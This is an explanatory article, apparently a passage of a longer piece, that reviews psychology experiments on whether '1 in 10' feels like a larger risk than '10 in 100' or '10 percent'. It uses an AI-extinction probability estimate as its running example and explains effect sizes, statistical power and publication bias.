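# The 1-in-X effect: how "1 in 10" and "10 percent" change the felt size of a catastrophe risk

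## What are the different ways of writing the same chance?

The same probability can be written in several ways. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Someone who puts that chance at 10 percent could also write it as "1 in 10", "2 in 20" or "10 in 100". "Percent" means "out of one hundred", so 10 percent is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.1. Dividing 1 by 10 or 2 by 20 also gives 0.1. In general, multiplying the top and bottom of a ratio by the same number N does not change its value, so N/(N × X) = 1/X.

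The 1-in-X effect is the tendency to judge a chance as larger when it is written as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100" or "10 percent". People also tend to find the risk more worrying in that form. Pighin, Savadori and colleagues named the effect in their 2011 paper, *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*. In their experiments, Italian adults read about risks such as catching malaria. The experiments compared one ratio with another, such as "1 in 200" with "5 in 1000", and later researchers extended the comparison to percentages.

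### Names for the formats

| Format | The running example | What changes from one chance to another |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-X | "1 in 10" | Only the bottom number, because the top is always 1 |
| N-in-NX | "2 in 20", "10 in 100" | The top number, the bottom number or both |
| Percentage | "10 percent" | Only the number in front of "percent", because the bottom is always one hundred |

Labels vary between papers. Pighin and colleagues wrote "N-in-X*N" for what the table calls N-in-NX. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a systematic review of research on presenting health probabilities, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) contrast "1 in X" with a "rate per 10ⁿ", a ratio whose bottom number is a power of ten, such as "12 in 100" or "2.5 per 1,000". "10 in 100" is both an N-in-NX ratio and a rate per power of ten, while "2 in 20" is only the former.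 "1 in 100" fits both of the review's labels, but researchers on this effect treat it as a 1-in-X ratio.

### What the experiments measure

In a typical experiment, people read a short scenario containing a probability and then answer a question about it. Pighin and colleagues asked volunteers to imagine a trip to Kenya and complete the sentence "the probability of being affected by malaria while traveling to Kenya is…" on a seven-point scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". This measures subjective probability, or how large the chance feels. Another question measured how worried the person would be, also on a seven-point scale. Ancker and colleagues call the first kind of answer a probability perception and the second a probability feeling, and note that other researchers call both "risk perception".

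Some researchers ask for a number instead. Sirota, Juanchich and Bonnefon (2018), in *“1-in-X” bias*, had some participants place the chance of catching a disease on a slider from 0 to 100, giving an estimate the researchers could check against the true value. They also measured intention by asking how likely the person would be to cancel the trip.

In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave each participant £1 and a choice between losing 5 pence for certain and entering a lottery with a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound. The average loss was 5 pence either way. Some participants read the chance of losing the lottery as "1 in 20" and others as "5 in 100", to test whether the wording made people more likely to choose the certain loss.

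### Reading the size of a difference

Researchers often summarise a gap between two sets of ratings with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap in units of the typical spread of answers:

g = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from their group's average, and the pooled version combines the spreads of the two groups. Hedges' g also includes a correction for small samples, which multiplies the result by about 1 − 3/(4n − 9), where n is the total number of people. Without the correction, it is called Cohen's d. With a hundred people, the two differ by less than 1 percent.

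In an invented experiment, fifty people read "1 in 10" and give an average rating of 4.5 on a seven-point scale, while fifty others read "10 in 100" and give an average of 4.0. The standard deviation is 1.25 in each group. Dividing the gap of 0.5 by 1.25 gives 0.4, and the correction doesn't change that figure to two decimal places. Psychologists conventionally call a g of about 0.2 small and one of about 0.5 medium. At 0.4 the two groups' ratings still overlap a great deal. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the "1 in 10" group would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 61 times in 100. Because g measures the gap relative to the spread of the ratings, a g of 0.4 doesn't mean that people think the risk is 40 percent larger.

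Choices need a different summary, because each person either takes an option or does not. The usual one is the odds ratio:

odds = share who take the option ÷ share who do not

odds ratio = odds in group 1 ÷ odds in group 2

Suppose 60 of 100 people refuse a gamble after reading "1 in 10", and 50 of 100 refuse it after reading "10 in 100". The odds of refusing are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 in the first group and 50 ÷ 50 = 1 in the second, so the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups. Dividing the second group's odds by the first's gives 1 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67, which describes the same result.

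Readers can easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of people. In the invented case, only a fifth more people refused, not half as many again. In one of the £1 experiments, 44 percent of participants chose the lottery when they read "1 in 20" and 62 percent when they read "5 in 100". Pighin and colleagues report that difference as an odds ratio of 2.07, although 62 is only about 1.4 times 44.

### Why the measures can disagree

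Changing the format can have a clear effect on one measure and a small one on another. Sirota and colleagues found a g of 0.63 when people rated the chance on a scale from "extremely low" to "extremely high". The effect was 0.19 across four experiments with numerical scales, and 0.17 for the stated likelihood of cancelling the trip. All three estimates are quite uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in who took part, is 0.35 to 0.91 for the verbal scale and 0.05 to 0.32 for the numerical ones.

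One likely reason is that a numerical scale has a correct answer. Someone who reads "1 in 13" can work out that this is a little under 8 percent and move the slider there, but no point between "extremely low" and "extremely high" is correct. The researchers tried to discourage arithmetic by asking for intuitions, using awkward pairs such as "1 in 13" and "7 in 91", and, in two of the experiments, putting the scale on a later screen. Adjusting for whether people said they had calculated made little difference to the results. This is some evidence against the idea that arithmetic masked a larger effect, though it relies on people's own reports. The other possibility is that "1 in 13" changes how large a chance feels more than it changes what people believe the number to be.

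A format can also change how large a chance seems without changing how much people worry about it. Icon arrays are grids of small figures with the affected ones coloured, but some designers draw only the affected figures. Ancker and colleagues found that, compared with a written rate such as "4 in 100", these partial pictures make a chance seem larger but do not change how concerned people feel. They rate the evidence for both results as strong.

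Choosing differs from rating a chance because the person also has to weigh the chance against a price. In another of the £1 experiments, Pighin and colleagues added a complete icon array showing every winning and losing ticket. On an eleven-point scale, participants rated the chance of losing at an average of 3.19 for "1 in 20" and 2.70 for "5 in 100", a difference that was not statistically significant. When new participants chose whether to take the lottery instead, 47 percent took it in the "1 in 20" version and 68 percent in the "5 in 100" version. The icon array may not have eliminated the effect on ratings, because the remaining gap was a g of about 0.18 and the researchers had planned for samples large enough to detect about 0.5. Still, we can't safely infer people's choices from their ratings, or the reverse. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) conclude in *How to Make Sense of the Making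 Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that no format is best for every outcome, so a claim about a format has to specify the outcome it concerns.

### Seeing one format or both

Results also depend on whether a person sees one version of the chance or two. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, distinguish joint evaluation, in which people judge options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they judge each one alone. The researchers regard the two as ends of a continuum, since someone who judges options one after another may remember the earlier ones.

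In one of the studies Hsee and colleagues review, participants imagined hiring a computer programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the required language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Participants who saw both candidates offered the experienced one $33,200 and the other $31,200, but those who saw only one offered $26,800 to the experienced programmer and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Hsee and colleagues explain such reversals by how easy each feature is to judge in isolation. Most students know what a 4.9 average means, but few can tell whether 70 programs is a lot until they see a candidate with 10.

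In separate evaluation, one group reads "1 in 10" and another reads "10 in 100". Most studies of the 1-in-X effect work this way, and Pighin and colleagues explained this choice in 2011. A patient usually hears a risk in one format, and a doctor who described two equal chances in different formats would be making what they called "an odd communicative move". Seeing both versions also prompts people to look for a consistent way of answering. The researchers warned that the effect might not appear at all under joint evaluation, where readers could notice that the two numbers are the same.

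Joint evaluation has also produced a result in the opposite direction, the ratio bias. In the classic experiment, people could win by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two trays. One tray held 3 red beans among 10 and the other 30 among 100, and people tended to prefer the larger tray. A common explanation is denominator neglect, in which people focus on the top number and give too little weight to the bottom one. The finding still appears in general advice, as when Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, cite the ratio-bias literature and tell readers that people see "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200". As Sirota and colleagues point out, ratio-bias experiments typically ask people to compare two ratios, while 1-in-X experiments ask how large a single one is. The jelly-bean task also differs in involving a choice and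 a prize. A choice does not always involve joint evaluation, since in the £1 experiments each person chose between a certain loss and a lottery but saw the lottery's chance in only one format.

One weakness of separate evaluation is that two groups may use the same rating scale with different standards of comparison in mind. An often-cited experiment from 1999 appeared to show this in an extreme form, when one group rated the number 9 as larger than another group rated 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced that result to the scale, which ran from 1 to 10. More than half of the people who rated 9 on it answered "9". On a slider without numbers, 221 was rated as larger than 9. But people using the slider still rated 9 as larger than others rated 009. Presumably everyone knew that the two are equal, and the leading zeros made people think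 of three-digit numbers as the standard.

A gap between ratings of "1 in 10" and "10 in 100" therefore does not show that anyone holds a false belief about the numbers. People might judge the two ratios against different standards, as they seem to do with 9 and 009. The numerical scales that Sirota and colleagues used help test this, because 8 percent is the same answer whichever ratio a person has read. The gap on those scales was smaller but did not disappear.

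### Counting cases and judging a single event

A probability can describe how often something happens in a group or how strongly someone expects a single event. A researcher could check the claim that "5 of every 100 patients have this side effect" by counting patients. The running example, "a 10 percent chance of extinction" from AI, is a judgment about a single event, because there is no group of similar worlds in which to count extinctions.

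Percentages and ratios can each describe a group or a single event. "10 percent of patients" and "10 in 100 patients" both describe a group, while "a 10 percent chance" and "a 1 in 10 chance" can both refer to one event. The important difference is whether the sentence identifies the group, which statisticians call the reference class. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, recommends wording such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes". "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes" is equally acceptable. The guide warns against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", because a reader cannot tell which people the figure covers.

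Experiments sometimes change both the number format and the kind of claim at once, which makes their results harder to interpret. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* (2024) describes one in which people saw more danger in "Of every 100 patients, ten are estimated to commit an act of violence" than in "A 10% chance of committing violence". The first version replaces the percentage with a ratio, but it also refers to a group of 100 patients, and either change could explain the difference.

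*Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* (2015), a review of how people revise a probability given new evidence, treats the two questions separately. Two studies in it held the percentages constant, varied only whether they described a share of a sample or the chance of a single event, and found no difference in how well people reasoned. A later re-analysis of one data set, however, found fewer correct answers when problems concerned an individual. These studies tested reasoning, not how large a chance feels.

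Most experiments on the 1-in-X effect use risks with a countable group behind them: travellers who might catch malaria, or tickets in a bowl.

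## How strong is the evidence that "1 in 10" feels larger than "10 in 100"?

The evidence that the 1-in-X effect exists is strong. The main pooled estimate of its size is g = 0.42, slightly below the conventional "medium". Results range from almost no difference in some experiments to about 0.9 in one, and the largest experiments mostly show smaller effects than the first ones. The evidence that the top number must be 1 is weaker than the effect's name suggests.

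### The first experiments

In 2011, Pighin and colleagues began with 63 patients on the maternity ward of an Italian hospital. They randomly assigned each woman a version of the Kenya scenario that gave the risk of malaria as either "1 in 200" or "5 in 1000", both of which equal 0.5 percent. Women who read "1 in 200" rated the probability at 3.8 out of 7 on average, against 3.1 for those who read "5 in 1000". Their average worry was 5.2, against 4.2. The format made almost no difference to how severe a disease the women thought malaria was, with averages of 3.6 and 3.5 on a five-point scale.

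The researchers also examined whether the women worried more because the chance felt larger. On its own, the format predicted worry with a standardised coefficient of 0.33. When they controlled for each woman's probability rating, the coefficient fell to 0.15 and was no longer significant. We would expect this result if the format affects worry through felt probability, but it isn't proof, because the experiment did not change felt probability separately from the format.

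With only 63 people, the size of the effect was very uncertain. The difference in probability ratings was about g = 0.63, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. Four follow-ups (2a to 2d) used employees of local offices and companies. A later experiment on icon arrays included two groups who saw no picture and read either "1 in 10" or "10 in 100".

| Experiment | People | Risk | Ratios | Average ratings | Approximate g |
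|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | Malaria | 1 in 200, 5 in 1000 | 3.8, 3.1 (out of 7) | 0.6 |
| 2a | 80 | Hepatitis A | 1 in 200, 5 in 1000 | 3.9, 2.9 (out of 7) | 0.9 |
| 2b | 100 | Down syndrome | 1 in 12, 10 in 120 | 7.5, 6.2 (out of 11) | 0.5 |
| 2c | 66 | Down syndrome | 3 in 48, 10 in 160 | 3.9, 3.7 (out of 7) | 0.1 |
| 2d | 87 | Domestic violence | 2 in 5, 40 in 100 | 5.0, 4.9 (out of 7) | 0.1 |
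| 4, without a picture | 96 | Down syndrome | 1 in 10, 10 in 100 | 7.4, 5.6 (out of 11) | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The values of g come from the published averages and test statistics. These give slightly different values for the last row, so it shows a range.

Experiment 2a tested whether the result was peculiar to malaria or to maternity patients. Office workers judging hepatitis A showed an even larger gap.

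Experiment 2b tested whether the number of digits could explain the effect. "1 in 200" has a one-digit number over a three-digit number, while "5 in 1000" has a one-digit number over a four-digit number. Someone who judged a ratio by the length of the bottom number relative to the top would find "5 in 1000" smaller for reasons unrelated to the 1. The researchers therefore switched to "1 in 12" and "10 in 120". By that rule, "10 in 120" should feel larger, because it has two digits over three rather than one over two. People still rated "1 in 12" higher.

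Experiments 2c and 2d tested whether people were reacting to the size of the group, since the 1-in-X ratio had the smaller bottom number in every earlier pair. Pighin and colleagues cite earlier work by the psychologist Yamaguchi, in which people rated a threat as more probable when it would affect 1 person in 10 than when it would affect 10 in 100. If the effect arises only because people feel safer in a larger group, "3 in 48" should feel larger than "10 in 160", even though neither has a 1 on top. The ratings were 3.9 and 3.7, and the difference was not significant. In Experiment 2d, which used a new scenario about domestic violence in Peru, "2 in 5" and "40 in 100" got almost identical ratings, although one bottom number is twenty times the other.

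### Does the top number have to be 1?

Pighin and colleagues took experiments 2c and 2d as evidence that the 1-in-X format itself causes the effect. If so, "1 in 10" should feel larger than "10 in 100", but "2 in 20" should not. If small denominators cause it instead, "2 in 20" should also feel larger than "10 in 100".

A result of "no difference" is only informative if the experiment had a good chance of detecting one. That chance is called the experiment's power. For two groups of n people each, the expected size of the test statistic is roughly

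expected test statistic = g × √(n ÷ 2)

Researchers usually call a result significant when the statistic is above about 1.96. Luck in who takes part moves it around its expected value, with a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose the true effect for these pairs was 0.42, the same as the pooled estimate for 1-in-X ratios, and that each experiment split its participants evenly:

- In experiment 2c, n was 33, so the expected statistic was 0.42 × √16.5, or about 1.71. Chance would carry it above 1.96 about 40 percent of the time.
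- In experiment 2d, n was 43.5, so the expected statistic was 0.42 × √21.75, or about 1.96. It would come out above the threshold about 50 percent of the time.

The chance of missing the effect in both experiments would then be 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 percent. For comparison, Sirota and colleagues planned their 2018 experiments with at least 90 people per group, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.42.

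Neither gap was statistically significant, but their sizes are more informative. They were about 0.12 and 0.06, which average 0.09 when weighted by sample size, with a 95 percent interval from about −0.23 to 0.40. An effect as large as 0.42 is therefore unlikely for these pairs, but an effect half that size would fit the data well.

The effect could be significant for pairs with a 1 and non-significant for pairs without one even if its size were similar in both. The effect sizes are 0.42 with a 1 and 0.09 without, a difference of 0.33 with an interval from about 0 to 0.7, so the evidence that they differ is borderline. The evidence looks stronger if the comparison uses only the larger effects from the 2011 experiments, but later studies indicate that those were probably overestimates.

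One newer result suggests that the number 1 has a special role. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, a conference poster by Savadori and Pighin (2025), summarises ten preregistered experiments, meaning that the plans were recorded before data collection. In one, 125 people rated how easy a ratio was to picture, and "1 in 50" was easier than "20 in 1000". Another, with 128 people, found that "3 in 50" was no easier to picture than "60 in 1000". But these two experiments measured how easy a ratio was to picture, not how large it felt, and the second was too small to rule out a modest difference.

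A direct test would show separate groups of people "1 in 10", "2 in 20" or "10 in 100" and ask how large the chance feels. It would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups.

### The 2014 meta-analysis

By 2014, some researchers were advising doctors to avoid the 1-in-X format. In *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon*, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues (2014) checked whether the evidence justified this advice. They ran five replications, three of which were not statistically significant. They then combined all five with the data from Pighin and colleagues in a meta-analysis, which averages the results of several experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Across 11 comparisons and 1,131 people, the average effect size (g) was 0.42, with a 95 percent interval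 from 0.29 to 0.54.

Three failures out of five can still lead to a positive conclusion, because an experiment with 65 people in each group has only about a two in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.42, and less than an even chance of detecting one of 0.33. A replication can miss the significance threshold and still add to the evidence if its difference points the same way as the others.

Sirota and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. An ordinary significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it. A Bayes factor can do either, so it was useful here, where most of the replications were non-significant. It favoured a real effect, and the researchers called the evidence "decisive", which by convention means the data are more than a hundred times as likely under one hypothesis as under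 the other. This kind of Bayes factor tests whether there is an effect but gives little information about its size, and it can't correct for unpublished experiments.

The effect shrank. In the 2011 paper, the five comparisons that set a 1-in-X ratio against one with larger numbers, without a picture, average about 0.6. The overall figure is 0.42, so the remaining comparisons must have averaged roughly 0.3. A drop like this is common when a finding starts with small experiments. A small experiment reaches significance only if the gap it measures is large, so the first published estimates tend to be too high.

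If ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.42 means that about 66 percent of those who read the 1-in-X format rate the chance above the other group's average, compared with 50 percent if the format had no effect. The ends of the confidence interval correspond to 61 and 71 percent. On a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the two groups' average ratings differ by about half a point.

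The effect was about the same for men and women, for older and younger people, and for people with high and low numeracy. It also didn't depend on cognitive reflection, the tendency to check an answer that comes to mind quickly.

### Later experiments

Sirota and colleagues' 2018 estimates, 0.63 on a verbal scale and 0.19 on numerical ones, fall on either side of 0.42. The higher figure is not quite comparable with the others because it is based on each participant's average rating of four diseases. Averaging removes some of the random variation in people's answers, which makes the standard deviation smaller and g larger. If a person's ratings of different diseases correlate at 0.5, a g of 0.63 for the average corresponds to about 0.50 for a single rating.

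The four diseases had chances of 1.2, 7.7, 14.3 and 33.3 percent, and the researchers found no sign that the format's effect differed between them. This matters for an estimate such as "1 in 10", because the best-known malaria experiments used a chance of only 0.5 percent. The 1-in-X ratio also got the higher average in all five 2018 experiments, although the difference was significant in only two.

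Sirota and Juanchich, in *Ratio format shapes health decisions*, followed in 2019 with three experiments on 1,912 British adults. They were mainly interested in decisions, but they also asked people to rate the chance on an eleven-point scale. The pooled g for those ratings was 0.36, with an interval from 0.24 to 0.47. The three experiments differed widely:

- For a risk of malaria, 605 people gave average ratings of 6.3 for "1 in 13" and 5.2 for "10 in 130".
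- For a side effect of a steroid, another 605 gave 5.1 for "1 in 20" and 3.8 for "5 in 100".
- For the same side effect, 702 people gave 5.2 for "1 in 20" and 4.9 for "10 in 200", a difference that was not significant.

The third result is hard to attribute to chance. With 702 people, the study would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.42, but the observed gap was only about 0.12, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.27. Several changes in the study could each have reduced the effect. The researchers chose participants who roughly matched the British adult population in age, gender and education. Participants also decided whether to take the drug before rating the chance on a later page, and the comparison ratio was "10 in 200" instead of "5 in 100".

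Sirota and Juanchich defended their mixed findings with a calculation. If the effect is real and each experiment has 80 percent power, exactly two of three experiments will give significant results 38.4 percent of the time. If there is no effect, this will happen 0.7 percent of the time, so the result is about 55 times as likely if the effect is real. But experiments with 600 or 700 people have far more than 80 percent power to detect an effect of 0.42 on ratings, so a non-significant result in one of them suggests that the size of the effect varies between settings. When the researchers allowed for this variation, the pooled g stayed at 0.36 but the interval widened to between 0.11 and 0.60.

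Almost all of these experiments asked people to imagine a risk. *Communicating Down's syndrome risk according to maternal age* (Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, 2015) tested a real one. At their first prenatal visit, pregnant women read their own age-based risk of having a child with Down syndrome in one of the two formats. Those who saw the 1-in-X format gave an average rating of 3.57, against 3.03 for the others. The standard deviation was 1.4 in each group, so the gap is about 0.39 standard deviations, and the effect was no weaker when the risk was personal and real. It was stronger among women with less education and among those in their first pregnancy. These subgroup findings are less secure than the overall result, and the education finding fits poorly with the 2014 result that numeracy made no difference, although schooling and numeracy are not the same thing.

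The results were similar when real money was at stake. In two of the £1 experiments in 2023, each with 130 participants, Pighin and colleagues asked people to rate the chance of losing the lottery before they chose. On an eleven-point scale, the average ratings were 4.07 for "1 in 20" and 3.06 for "5 in 100" when the description was short and abstract, and 4.27 and 2.93 when it mentioned tickets in a bowl.

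Clelland and Haigh (2025), in *There is a 1 in 10 chance of catching Ebola*, report the largest single test outside the Italian and Essex research groups. They asked whether the severity of an outcome changes the effect. In the first experiment, described more fully in Clelland's doctoral thesis, *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension* (2022), 697 people imagined a trip to Sierra Leone and read that they had some chance of catching either Ebola or Lyme disease. They then estimated that chance on a slider from 0 to 100. Relative to the true chance, estimates were almost ten percentage points higher when people read the 1-in-X format. The effect was 0.42 for Ebola and 0.49 for Lyme disease, which was not a significant difference.

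That overall effect of 0.45 is more than twice what Sirota and colleagues found on numerical scales, even though Clelland used the same pairs of ratios. Clelland, however, excluded 142 volunteers who said they had calculated the answer. Excluding them could have inflated the effect if calculating makes people less prone to it, but adjusting for calculation changed little in the 2018 experiments. Clelland also recruited through social media and university mailing lists, while Sirota and colleagues used paid online workers. The type of scale alone does not explain why some experiments show larger effects than others.

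### Experiments that found no clear effect

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jie (*Frequency or total number?*, 2022) asked American online workers to imagine a business trip to a country of one billion people. In the second of five studies, 207 participants read that the virus had infected "1 in every 10,000" people, "10 in every 100,000" or "100 in every 1,000,000". They rated the risk of travelling on a five-point scale, and the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The "1 in every 10,000" group gave the highest average rating, by 0.10 of a standard deviation over the second group and 0.17 over the third. A larger study added "1,000 in every 10,000,000" and again found no significant differences among the four groups. When the top number reached 10,000 or more, people rated the risk somewhat higher, which is the opposite of the 1-in-X effect.

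Jie suggests that a small 1-in-X effect may have been present, but that denominator neglect worked against it once the numbers became very large. Both studies were preregistered, so Jie is unlikely to have picked out a convenient result. But they are weaker evidence against the 2014 estimate than they might seem. In the first study, the gap between the "1 in 10,000" group and the other two groups combined was about 0.13, with an interval from about −0.15 to 0.42. Most people also chose 2 or 3 on the five-point scale, which left little room for a difference to show. A chance of 1 in 10,000 is also a thousand times smaller than 1 in 10, so the result may not apply to the larger chance.

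Jie describes two 2009 experiments by Price and Matthews that are closer to the running example. They held the chance at 10 or 30 percent and varied the bottom number from 10 to 1000, which covers both "1 in 10" and "10 in 100". When participants could see both numbers in the ratio, the size of the bottom number made no detectable difference. This conflicts with the 2011 result for "1 in 10" and shows that the effect does not always appear, even when the chance is 10 percent.

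Pighin and colleagues reported in a footnote that they found no effect when they repeated the malaria experiment with 56 doctors at an Italian hospital. The average rating was 4.5 for both ratios. The researchers suggested that doctors may grow less sensitive to the format because they use such ratios every day. However, the interval for the difference ran from −0.7 to +0.7 points. That range includes the gap of a little over half a point that an effect of 0.42 would produce in this group, so doctors may be just as susceptible as their patients.

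The table below lists the later estimates. A positive number means people rated the 1-in-X format higher. Brackets give the 95 percent interval where the researchers reported one.

| Year | Researchers | What the estimate covers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Sirota and colleagues | 11 comparisons, 1,131 people | 0.42 (0.29 to 0.54) |
| 2015 | Pighin and colleagues | Pregnant women judging their own risk | 0.39 |
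| 2018 | Sirota and colleagues | Verbal scale, 192 people | 0.63 (0.35 to 0.91) |
| 2018 | Sirota and colleagues | Numerical scales, about 780 people | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.32) |
| 2019 | Sirota and Juanchich | Three experiments, 1,912 people | 0.36 (0.24 to 0.47) |
| 2022 | Jie | Second study, 207 people | 0.10 and 0.17 |
| 2023 | Pighin and colleagues | Lottery, abstract description, 130 people | 0.38 (0.03 to 0.73) |
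| 2023 | Pighin and colleagues | Lottery, tickets in a bowl, 130 people | 0.51 (0.15 to 0.86) |
| 2025 | Clelland and Haigh | First experiment, 697 people | 0.45 (0.3 to 0.6) |

### Could publication bias explain the effect?

Journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, and researchers often don't write up experiments that find no effect. An average of published results can therefore overstate an effect or suggest one where none exists. Sirota and Juanchich raise this problem and say they reported every experiment they ran on the question, including the one that found no significant difference.

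Statisticians often look for publication bias by checking whether small experiments show larger effects than big ones. If only significant results are published, the published small experiments will be those that found unusually large effects. No published meta-analysis appears to have combined the experiments since 2014 with the earlier ones or tested the whole set this way. The 2011 comparisons involving a 1-in-X ratio had between 63 and 100 participants each and an average effect of about 0.6. The four later experiments with more than 600 participants, three by Sirota and Juanchich and one by Clelland and Haigh, had an average effect of about 0.37. Publication bias would produce the pattern in this rough comparison, but so might the change from Italian volunteers with paper questionnaires to British and online samples.

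Bias from selective reporting is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Clelland and Haigh registered their plan in advance, which makes selective reporting harder, and their result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Savadori and Pighin also report the effect in a pilot study and in all five later experiments in which people rated a probability, with 125 to 342 participants each. Their poster doesn't give effect sizes, so these experiments are evidence that the effect exists but don't help estimate its size.

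The evidence also depends somewhat on a small number of researchers. Most of the experiments come from groups around Pighin and Savadori in Trento and Sirota and Juanchich in Essex, and the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon co-wrote papers with both groups. Outside these groups, Clelland and Haigh found an effect about as large as the 2014 estimate, while Jie found at most a small one.

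## Does "1 in 10" also feel larger than "10 percent"?

It probably does. The 2014 meta-analysis can't settle the question because it mainly compared ratios with other ratios, such as "1 in 12" with "10 in 120". A smaller set of experiments included percentages, and in most of them people rated the 1-in-X format as the larger chance. The results conflict on whether "10 in 100" also feels larger than "10 percent".

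### A comparison of four formats

The largest direct comparison comes from *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran four online surveys in the UK in June and July 2020 to find out how best to tell people their own risk of dying if they caught the virus. The last survey had 2,500 participants, who matched the UK population in age and sex.

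In experiment 4.2, participants imagined receiving a personal estimate of this risk. Each person rated five estimates in random order: 0.1, 1, 5, 12 and 20 percent. One group read them as percentages, and three other groups read them as "x in 100", "x in 1000" or "1 in x". These four groups contained about 1,770 people, who answered by moving an unnumbered slider between "very low risk" and "very high risk". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 0 to 100.

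At every risk level, ratings were lowest for percentages and highest for "1 in x". The table shows how much higher the average rating was for each ratio than for percentages at the four levels from 1 to 20 percent.

| Format | A 5 percent risk in this format | Typical gap above percentages | Range across the four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| x in 100 | "5 in 100" | 10 points | 9.0 to 11.3 |
| x in 1000 | "50 in 1000" | 13 points | 10.8 to 16.5 |
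| 1 in x | "1 in 20" | 30 points | 28.7 to 34.0 |

These are points on the slider, not percentage points of risk. A gap of 30 means that, on average, people who read "1 in 20" put their answer almost a third of the slider's length closer to "very high risk" than people who read "5%".

The gap is very large by the standards of this research. The format accounted for 12 to 17 percent of the variation in ratings at these four levels. Given the gaps in the table, that implies a standard deviation of roughly 24 to 29 points within a group. A 30-point gap is therefore a little more than one standard deviation, over twice the 0.42 standard deviations that the 2014 meta-analysis found between ratios.

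The gap may be smaller for very low risks. At 0.1 percent, the format accounted for only 6 percent of the variation, and Freeman and colleagues suggest that "1 in x" may have less effect as x grows. They did not test a 10 percent chance, but the gap was about 30 points at both 5 and 12 percent.

### How much of the gap comes from the 1?

Rewriting "10 percent" as "1 in 10" makes two changes. It replaces a percentage with a ratio, and it puts a 1 on top. The "x in 100" group helps to separate them, because "10 in 100" is a ratio without a 1 on top. In their discussion, Freeman and colleagues give the gap between percentages and "x in 100" as 11 points, slightly above the 10 in their results, so the share of the total that comes from leaving percentages is:

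11 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.37

With the lower figure of 10, the share is 0.33. Either way, switching to a ratio accounts for roughly a third of the gap, and switching to "1 in x" accounts for the rest. The calculation treats one point near the bottom of the slider as equal to one point near the middle, but people may not have used the slider that way.

The larger part has a more serious problem. Each participant rated five chances, so the design was partly joint evaluation, and the ratings of the 1 percent risk show how much this mattered. That risk is "1 in 100" in both the "x in 100" and the "1 in x" format, yet the "1 in x" group rated it at least 17 points higher, based on the ranges in the table.

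Freeman and colleagues attribute this to the other risks each group saw. Someone who has just read "20 in 100" can easily see that "1 in 100" is much smaller. Someone who has just read "1 in 5" has to compare the bottom numbers, which is probably harder. Among people who saw the 1 percent risk first, the two groups' ratings did not differ.

So at 1 percent, the whole difference between "x in 100" and "1 in x" came from context. At the other levels the wording also differed, so the 1-in-X effect could explain part of the difference, but we can't tell how much from the averages. The 20-point difference between the two formats is about 0.7 or 0.8 of a standard deviation, well above 0.42, as we would expect if context inflated it. A reader who sees a single estimate of extinction risk is like the people who saw a chance first, so the 30-point figure is probably too high for that reader. It may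 be a better guide for someone reading a list of several researchers' estimates.

An experiment with lotteries found a different pattern across formats. In *The Effect of Different Graphical and Numerical Likelihood Formats on Perception*, Oudhoff and Timmermans (2015) asked 192 people to judge two sets of four lotteries. Each person saw the chances in one numerical format. Pighin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a chance written as "1 in 27", "37 in 1000" or "3.7%". On a scale from 1 to 9, the lotteries' average rating was 4.38 for 1-in-X ratios, 3.30 for ratios out of 100 and 3.31 for percentages.

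In this experiment the 1-in-X format produced the entire gap, and switching from a percentage to an ordinary ratio made no difference. The gap was about 1.1 points, or 13 percent of the scale's length, less than half the proportion Freeman and colleagues found. Context may have inflated it too, because these participants also judged several chances in one format.

The effect also appeared in the lotteries, so it isn't limited to threats. A 1-in-X chance of winning seemed larger and made people more willing to take part. Participants responded fastest to this format, in 5.65 seconds on average, compared with 6.50 for percentages and 7.31 for ratios out of 100. Adding a bar chart or icon array lowered the ratings of people with weaker numerical skills but had no overall effect on the others.

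The averages for percentages and ratios out of 100 were nearly identical, but there could still be a small difference. If the three groups were the same size, each had 64 people, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about -0.35 to +0.35 standard deviations.

### Does "10 in 100" feel larger than "10 percent"?

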